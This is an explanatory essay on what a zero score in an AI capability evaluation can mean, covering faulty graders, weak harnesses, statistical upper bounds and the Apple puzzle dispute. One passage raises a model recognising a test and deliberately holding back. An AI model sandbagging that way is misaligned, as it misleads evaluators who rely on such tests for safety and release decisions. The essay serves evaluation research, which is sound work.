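# Evaluating AI capabilities when a model scores zero

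## What a score of zero can mean

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a task and checks the result against a fixed standard. Developers and governments run these tests to follow progress and to decide whether a new model is safe to release. For dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, a score of zero is reassuring, and the decision to release a model can depend on what that zero means.

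The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives results on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never reached the end.

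Suppose an official had to brief a minister on those ten failures alone. The minister would want to know whether Opus 4.6 can carry out the attack, and how soon some model will be able to. Soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. Whether Opus 4.6 could have done it is less clear, even in hindsight. AISI ended each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 4.6 was still completing more steps as it approached that limit.

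An attempt is one run at the task, from a fresh start until the model succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget. A zero result is an evaluation in which no attempt succeeded. The success probability is the chance that one attempt by a given model, under stated conditions, completes the task. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they have to infer it from the number of successes. The conditions include the harness, which is the software that gives the model the task and tools and manages how much earlier text it can still use. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or training.

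The words "under stated conditions" matter because a score depends partly on how the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks far more than changing the model version did.

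### Four explanations

If a restaurant owner asks a new cook for a cheese soufflé on ten evenings and is served a flat one each time, there are at least four possible explanations.

- *A faulty test.* Every soufflé rose in the oven, but the waiter took twenty minutes to bring it to the table, by which time any soufflé has sunk. The best cook in the country would have got the same result.
- *Under-elicitation.* The kitchen had no whisk, or the owner allowed ten minutes for a dish that needs forty. With a whisk and an hour, the same cook succeeds.
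- *Rare success.* The cook manages a good soufflé about once in thirty tries. Ten evenings are then too few, since a run of ten failures will happen about seven times in ten.
- *An absent capability.* The cook does not know that the egg whites must be beaten separately, and no equipment or patience will make up for that.

The AI counterpart of the slow waiter is a scoring program that rejects correct answers, or a task that depends on a missing file. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts a well-known 2024 case that corresponds to the missing whisk. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another team then built a better harness, Project Naptime, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it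 could try repeatedly. The starting score was 5% rather than zero, but a weak harness could produce a zero in the same way.

The token budget can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt, and scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average. They used only twelve problems, so the average gain amounts to between one and two problems per model, and it varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. A larger budget is worth trying, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a failure to improve may reflect either a real limit of the model or a limit imposed by the set-up, for instance through poor context management. They suggest a limit of the model in one case. Claude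 Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they ran on The Last Ones, stopped completing new steps well before its tokens ran out, which they interpret as an apparent floor in its capability.

More than one of the four explanations can apply at once (a slow waiter *and* no whisk), and the boundaries between them are not sharp. If an afternoon's lesson would fix the cook's mistakes, we could say either that the owner failed to elicit a skill or that the cook lacked it. Elicitation can include training, so evaluators have to agree on how much training still counts. There is also no sharp line between rarely succeeding and being unable to do a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of what training adds to a model's reasoning, treats capability as a success probability and counts a task as out of reach below about 2.3%, which is roughly the upper bound on that probability after 128 straight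 failures. By that rule, a model that solves a task once in a hundred tries lacks the capability, even though someone who can run ten thousand tries and recognise a success could still use the model to solve it.

The problem with a zero score depends on its cause. If the test is faulty or the elicitation is poor, the method is to blame, and more attempts of the same kind will only repeat the error. If the model succeeds rarely, the method is sound but there is too little data. If the model lacks the capability, the score is correct, but it doesn't show how far the model is from having it. A model that needs one more round of training and a model that needs a decade of research will both score zero, however many attempts they are given.

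The right explanation for a zero also depends on which claim it is meant to support. AISI has a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", built to test attacks on the systems that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April tests. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure does not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The zero is a valid measurement of performance on the whole task, but not of the industrial skill, because the model never reached the part where it could have used that skill.

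### Why a success proves more than a failure

Seeing a model complete a task largely settles whether it can do it. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that a success "conclusively establishes" the capability and so gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but that a failure gives no corresponding upper bound. The reason is partly logical. One working combination of prompt, tools and budget is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out every combination, including those nobody has invented yet, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best.

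A single success shows only that the model's probability of success under the tested conditions is above zero, provided the scoring was sound. It does not show that the model will succeed again. To exclude lucky one-offs, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only after the model succeeds in at least two independent attempts. A success also does not show that the model would succeed under other conditions. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so the three attacks Mythos Preview completed show what it can do to small, weakly defended networks. AISI says it cannot tell from these attacks whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

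Some philosophers define capability in terms of reliability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on one such account, in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is displaying it on a given occasion. The cook without a whisk is competent but can't display that competence until someone provides a whisk.

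A model might also score zero because it recognised the test and held back. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of testing by observed behaviour, such tests give no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. The evaluator would then have failed to elicit the ability, possibly despite supplying everything the task needs.

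Failures carry information. Absence of evidence does not prove absence, but it does make absence more likely, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong about probability. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains this with the wartime suspicion that Japanese Americans had organised a secret network of saboteurs. No sabotage occurred. A secret network might have been biding its time, but the lack of sabotage was still more likely if there was no network than if there was one, so it should have lowered people's confidence that the network existed.

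The condition carries over directly. A zero result is evidence that a capability is absent if, and only if, the zero would have been less likely had the capability been present. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the model can, after the test = odds before the test × (chance of a zero if it can ÷ chance of a zero if it cannot)

If the model cannot do the task, a zero is certain, so the denominator of the fraction is 1. If the model can do the task, with success probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance of a zero in a sound test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows the result after ten failures for an evaluator who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model could do the task.

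| What "the model can do it" would mean, and the state of the test | Chance of ten failures if it can | Probability that it can, after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 30% of attempts; the test is sound | 3% | 3% |
| Succeeds in 5% of attempts; the test is sound | 60% | 37% |
| Succeeds in 30% of attempts; 20% chance that the test cannot register success | 22% | 18% |
| The test certainly cannot register success | 100% | 50% |

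In the last row, the evaluator has learnt nothing. The row above it is perhaps more instructive, because it shows that a modest doubt about the test limits how much the evaluator can learn by repeating it. After a thousand failures instead of ten, the probability in that row would still be about 17%, since nearly all of what remains comes from the chance that the test was broken. The evaluator can lower it further only by inspecting the test.

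Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed evaluation does not on its own provide strong evidence that a capability is missing. That seems right if the question is what a model could do with any harness and any amount of further training, but it is too strong for the conditions tested. Ten failures by Opus 4.6 make it quite unlikely that the model would complete The Last Ones 30% of the time with AISI's harness and 100 million tokens. They are much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could get it to do with better tools and more money. Developers have used this kind of evidence to argue that their models are safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that their safety cases relied primarily on inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

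### The present model and a later one

All of this concerns a model that the evaluator already has. The minister also asked when some model will succeed, which is a different kind of question. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish the two by whether evaluators can interact with the model. They can test an existing model directly, but they have to infer a future model's capabilities from existing ones. Another experiment can in principle correct an error about the existing model, while an error about the future one may come to light only when that model succeeds.

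A score of zero can soon be followed by success, as happened with Cooling Tower. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during the model's development) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. In April, it might have been correct to say that the model could not complete Cooling Tower under AISI's conditions, but it would have been wrong to add that success was a long way off. The later success does not show why the earlier version failed. Further development may have supplied something that was missing, or it may have made a rare success more frequent. AISI says that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

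Forecasting is hardest for what Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, calls "pre-emergence" tasks, which humans can perform and current AI systems cannot perform at all. In practice, the category has to include tasks on which every model does no better than guessing, since a model that picks randomly among four options will score about 25% without any skill. Emergence is the rise from the level of guessing to a score clearly above it as models improve. For example, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

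Before emergence, every final score is zero, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Erdil concludes that for such tasks they should reason from the computation and data a task demands instead of from past scores. Whether or not he is right, evaluators call a task "pre-emergence" because models have scored zero on it, so anything that can produce a zero can also produce that label. If the test was faulty, or if nobody gave the models enough budget, an existing model may already be able to do the task.

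The sections below cover the evidence that can narrow these possibilities, roughly in the order an evaluator might gather it. They start with audits of the test and repeated attempts, then move to partial progress, further training and comparison across models, and then to reasoning from resources, history and expert judgement. After that, they cover the claims of inability that developers base on a score of zero.

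## Zeros produced by the test or its settings

Inspecting a test usually takes fewer resources than repeating it, and it can reveal zeros that the test itself caused. In a dispute that began in June 2025 over how well AI models solve puzzles, some of the zeros came from the test, but others remained after critics corrected it.

### The puzzle experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. It used four puzzles because the team could make them harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

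- *Tower of Hanoi.* The solver moves a stack of N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- *Checker Jumping.* N red and N blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a line with one empty space between them. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or by jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
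- *River Crossing.* N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be in the company of another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three pairs, and three people in larger ones.
- *Blocks World.* The solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, comparing each with a version that answers without long reasoning first. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens. For every puzzle size, the team analysed 25 answers per model, all in the requested format. A simulator played through the moves, and an answer failed if any move was illegal.

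Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. The drop came at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing, where the three-pair puzzle has an 11-move solution. The first version of the paper, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025), described accuracy as "collapsing to zero"; the revised version changes this to "near-zero". Close to the collapse, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, even though they had most of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in how such models reason.

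### Crossings that nobody can make

On 10 June 2025 Alex Lawsen, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, completed a reply that named Anthropic's model Claude Opus as its first author. Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. A boat for *k* people, where *k* is two or three, can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number. Every answer to the six-pair puzzle was therefore certain to score zero, including a correct reply that the crossing was impossible.

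Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain, somewhat indirectly, that these sizes need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They also argue that the correction leaves their finding intact, because most models had already failed at three pairs. The data support this argument. Puzzles with three, four and five pairs all have solutions, so the zeros there need another explanation.

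A team at the Spanish National Research Council then repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that the model reliably brought as many as 100 pairs across. (Their abstract has "over 100", but the experiments stop at 100.)

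Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat had four seats. One pair can take another pair across, row back together and fetch the next, repeating this until everyone is over after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the rule about company is never broken. Gemini did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences work. The replication shows that the number of pairs was not the real obstacle, but it doesn't explain why Apple's models failed at three pairs. Gemini found that puzzle easy, so the difference may lie in the model.

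### Answers too long to write

Lawsen's other main objection was about Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. To move N disks, the solver has to move the top N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Apple instructed the models to list every move, and a long enough list will not fit into 64,000 tokens.

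The table assumes ten tokens per move. Its last two columns give the chance of writing the whole list without a mistake if the model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
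| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The objection is plainly correct at fifteen disks, where the answer is about five times too long, but not at eight or ten. In the first version of the reply, Opus and Lawsen claimed that the experiments "systematically exceed" the output limit at the sizes where models failed. They assumed that a model rewrites the entire list after every move, which makes the token count grow with the square of the number of moves. By their formula, seven disks would need about 80,000 tokens, yet the models Apple tested solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles roughly as long as the seven-disk one. The second version changes the wording to "risk exceeding", counts ten tokens per move, puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and admits that accuracy collapses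 before that point.

Lawsen has since called the reply a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes, he wrote that he had meant it as "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the admission to dismiss the entire reply. Dismissing the first version's token argument is fair, but the reply is still correct that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat.

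Shojaee and colleagues answered the token objection by removing puzzles with more than twelve disks and by checking where the answers first went wrong. The first illegal move came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten, long before the models reached their token limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini for only the next few moves from the current position at a time, which kept each answer short. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most of those attempts, they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

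So the zeros had at least two causes. The River Crossing test was impossible with six or more pairs. In Tower of Hanoi with eight to ten disks, the models made mistakes even though the puzzle was solvable and they had more than enough room to write out the solution.

### Failed reasoning or accumulated slips

It is still unclear what the Hanoi mistakes show about the models. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves requested grew, and the decline fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The researchers concluded that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

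Shojaee and colleagues had already looked at one kind of randomness by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with ordinary random sampling it had scored 18.2% there and collapsed at nine. This doesn't rule out slips, because a model can lose track of a disk at temperature zero too. Their other observations are harder to explain with a fixed slip rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, so it must have got well over 99% of those moves right, and at that rate it should have solved eight disks quite often. Its mistakes apparently become more frequent as the puzzle grows. In some cases it got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

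Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the solution procedure and found that it didn't help. For Tower of Hanoi, we would expect this if the models already knew the procedure but failed to carry it out. The Checker Jumping experiment is weaker than it looks because the prompt described a trial-and-error search, with instructions to back out of dead ends, and following such a search can take far more steps than the solution itself. The later study *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy for both puzzles, so it is a cleaner test of execution.

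More recent models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four. It reports high accuracy on small puzzles followed by abrupt drops, often of more than 50%. The paper interprets the abruptness as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, on the hypothesis that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually. Its own approximation for Tower of Hanoi undermines this interpretation. As in the table above, the approximation multiplies together the chances of getting each move right, so a model with a constant 1% error rate per move would fall from 73% accuracy at five disks to below 1% at nine.

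If a model scores zero because of occasional slips, a set-up that keeps them from spreading should let it succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle among a very large number of small model calls and completed its more than one million steps without a mistake. Gemini failed even when it had to make only a few moves at a time, so dividing the task is not always enough.

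Letting the model write a program is simpler still. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the fifteen-disk solution. They reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning, much as a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when ordinary chatbots can run code.

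They are arguing about different claims. Apple's zero is evidence about what a model can work out unaided, but poor evidence about what someone could do with the model. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested a different reasoning task. Without tools, two leading models got 1 and 0 answers right out of 100 at the greatest depth. When they could write and run code, the strictest count was 44 out of 50. For a decision about whether a model is dangerous, the result with tools matters more, because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to give them up.

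### Graders that reject correct answers

Finding a faulty item in most benchmarks takes people who know the subject and have time to read, whereas a mathematician can prove that a puzzle has no solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an effort to find faulty items in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and its own fix must pass tests that it never sees. Three experts had already reviewed each problem independently in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

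Two years later OpenAI went back to 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had flaws that made the task extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human. In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for a problem from a tool called Pylint require a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working fix that used a different one would fail. In another 26, the tests were too broad. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three. The remaining seven had other defects.

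If all 82 problems were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 84% on the benchmark, and the best published score was 80.9%. Much of the gap between that score and 100% may therefore have come from missing information rather than a lack of ability. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model had trouble with. The failures on the other 56 problems in the audit may well reflect a real lack of ability.

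Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that it evidently knew from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore fail a model that solves the problem without having seen the answer and pass one that has seen it, so a sudden success on such a test doesn't prove that the earlier zeros were the model's fault.

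Mathematics benchmarks have the same issue. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, published a corrected edition in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When the error is in the reference answer, the grader marks every correct solution wrong, so a better model is more likely to score zero on that problem.

### One model, two harnesses

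A sound test can still give very different scores with different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

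The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other models, since they all run on the standard harness. The higher figure is more useful for judging what Astra can do at its best. Neither figure is zero, but more than a third of the total score depended on the harness.

### How to audit a zero

These cases suggest five checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. *Run a correct solution through the grader.* An evaluator who had tried to write a reference solution for River Crossing with six pairs would have discovered the problem in an afternoon. The solution should come from someone who hasn't seen the grader. In SWE-bench Verified the original repair passes the tests by design, and the trouble appears only when a second programmer solves the same problem differently.

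2. *Have a person do the task under the same limits.* The person should get the same instructions, tools and answer format as the model, and no background knowledge that the model lacks. A SymPy expert who read only the official description would repair one fault and fail. For long tasks this is expensive, and the evaluator may have to settle for a person attempting the steps on which the model failed.

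3. *Read the transcripts.* Two attempts with the same score can have ended for quite different reasons. An illegal move at step 40 is a mistake. An answer that breaks off in mid-list has hit a limit, and a model that replies that no solution exists may be right. Opus and Lawsen quote one Hanoi answer that stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long", which is a refusal to finish and says little about ability. Better answer formats help here. In *LEAD*, the model has to write down the position after each move, so a reader can tell a badly chosen move from a lost disk.

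4. *Raise the time and token limits.* The evaluator should increase them until further increases stop changing the result, or else choose tasks that stay well inside them. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) takes the second course and uses Tower of Hanoi with at most eight disks. If the models leave most of their budget unspent, as Apple's did, a larger one is unlikely to help.

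5. *Vary the harness.* At a minimum this means allowing the tools that ordinary users have, dividing the task into smaller steps, and trying whatever set-up the model's developer recommends. Apple's zeros at ten disks would probably pass the first four checks, since the puzzle has a solution, the answer fits and the transcripts contain illegal moves. They may well not survive this one. An evaluator who reports such a result should therefore attach the conditions to it, for example "no success in 25 attempts, in a single answer, without tools".

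## Repeating the attempt: bounds and rare successes

A model that scores zero on a sound test may still succeed occasionally. An evaluator can investigate this by running the same task repeatedly. Each further failure lowers the highest success probability compatible with the results. The evaluator can calculate this upper bound from the number of attempts alone.

### The bound after a run of failures

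A model with success probability *p* fails all of *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

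| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures on The Last Ones are therefore compatible with a success probability of up to 25.9%. Apple's puzzles had 25 answers per size, so a score of zero at a given size is compatible with a success probability of up to 11.3%.

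To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in at most 1% of attempts, an evaluator needs 299 failures and no successes, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 failures, a number that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for the false alarms of an AI-text detector.

An evaluator who tries to show that a rate is below 1% will often be unable to, even when the rate is that low. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a statistics paper on runs of failures, works out the case of a true rate of 0.5%. At that rate, all 299 attempts fail only 22% of the time. For a 95% chance that all 299 fail, the true rate would have to be below about one in 5,800.

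The 95% means that if evaluators followed this procedure on many models, the bound would be at or above the true success probability at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a given model's success probability has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions* adds that the guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance. An evaluator who restarts the count after every success will eventually get 299 failures in a row from a model that succeeds 1% of the time, after about 1,900 attempts on average.

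The usual ways of putting error bars on a score fail when the score is zero. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion gives zero, and so does resampling the results at random (the bootstrap), because every resample is also all zeros. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum optimisation, recorded no successes in 12 trials and in 30 trials, and reported upper bounds of 22.1% and 9.5% instead of claiming that success was impossible. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning in medicine to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

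### Estimates that start from a prior

The upper bound is a worst case, and the minister may prefer a best guess. Bayesian statistics provides one, but the evaluator must first state a prior, meaning how plausible each value of *p* seemed before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* failures, the evaluator weights each value by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced those failures. The weighted average is 1/(*n* + 2), which is also the chance that the next attempt succeeds. After ten failures, this chance is one in twelve.

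A uniform prior is an odd starting point for a hard task, because it implies an even chance of success on the first attempt. The table compares it with three alternatives. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice that puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. The pessimistic prior is what the uniform prior becomes after 98 failures, perhaps by a similar model. The last prior gives a 50% chance that the model cannot do the task at all, and is uniform otherwise.

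| Prior | Estimate before testing | After 10 failures | After 100 failures | After 300 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Pessimistic | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Even chance that success is impossible | 25% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The estimates in the top three rows start far apart and end within a factor of two of each other. The 300 failures therefore largely settle disagreement about how rare success is, but not about whether it is possible. The estimate in the last row keeps falling relative to the others, because each failure also makes it more likely that the true value is exactly zero. An evaluator who believes some tasks are beyond a model and one who believes every task has some small probability of success will disagree more, in relative terms, the longer the model fails.

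*First time seeing a rare event*, a short note on these formulas, calls the rule of three robust because the ordinary and Bayesian calculations both lead to it. That is true for vague priors, but with the pessimistic prior in the table, the 95% limit after ten failures is 2.7%, about a tenth of the standard bound.

The same note gives the interval after a first success. If the success comes on attempt *n*, the 95% interval under the Jeffreys prior runs from about 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n*. The upper end is about 50% higher than before, and the lower end is now above zero. One success in a hundred attempts therefore makes a rate below 0.1% implausible, which no number of failures could have done.

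### One task or a hundred

A hundred failures can come from a hundred attempts at one task or from one attempt at each of a hundred tasks. The bound is 3% either way, but with a single task it limits the model's success probability on that task, while with a hundred tasks it limits only the average across them, and the model may be much better at some than at others. A model that always fails 99 of the tasks and succeeds at the remaining one 95% of the time would still score zero on the whole set in one test out of twenty.

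The right design depends on the claim being tested. An official worried about one attack should ask for repeated attempts at that attack. A developer who claims that a model has no useful hacking skill needs many different tasks, and the bound covers only tasks like those in the sample. Most benchmarks are closer to the second design, so a zero on a benchmark of a hundred tasks is weak evidence about any one of them.

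### Failures with a common cause

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so a hundred attempts can be identical, and the evaluator learns little more from them than from one.

Usually the overlap is only partial. Suppose an evaluator spreads a hundred attempts evenly over ten prompts. If the prompt alone decides whether the model succeeds, there are effectively only ten results, and the bound is 25.9%. If the prompt makes no difference, the bound is 3%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but the evaluator can't tell where without at least a few successes to see whether they cluster under certain prompts.

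More attempts cannot remove a doubt about the test itself, and if the doubt is serious enough, they cannot give a 95% bound on the model's success rate. If there is a 10% chance that the set-up makes success impossible, the chance of seeing only failures is at least 10%, even after a million attempts. A 95% bound requires that chance to fall to 5%. If the chance of such a fault is only 2%, a hundred failures still give an upper bound of about 3.4%. Evaluators should therefore audit the test until the chance of such a fault is well under 5% before running more attempts.

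### The cost of a success

A model that fails 98 times out of 100 may still be able to do the job, because attempts can be cheap and the failures can be ignored. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that sets hacking challenges for AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

Irregular gives two examples from tests of a leading model. On a challenge about the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, the model succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965 on average. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this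 manageable. That seems right for a criminal who can try many targets and loses nothing by failing. It fits less well for a spy agency attacking one well-guarded system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and permanently close off the route. Irregular makes this exception too, and warns that prices fall, so a cost that is prohibitive this year may not be next year.

With no successes, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is quite different from one abandoned after $2. The rule of three turns this spending into a lower bound on the cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* dollars, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. Since *p* is at most about 3/*n*, a success costs at least about *cn*/3, or one third of the money already spent. An evaluator who spent $10,000 without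 success can say with 95% confidence that a success costs at least about $3,300 in that set-up, compared with about 67 cents for an evaluator who stopped after $2.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of Irregular's suggestions, that zero successes likely indicate a capability threshold, while any success rate above zero only determines how much a success costs. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail every attempt in 37% of hundred-attempt tests, so two evaluators could easily test the same model and put it on opposite sides of the threshold.

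### Sampling until something passes

Once a model succeeds occasionally, an evaluator can try to measure its success rate instead of only setting an upper bound on it. The number of attempts needed is hard to know in advance. A thousand attempts are more than necessary for a question that the model solves half the time, but far too few for one that it solves once in 50,000 tries.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called PassUntil, in which the evaluator grades each answer as the model produces it and stops once *r* answers have passed. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success probability is *r*/*K*. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems.

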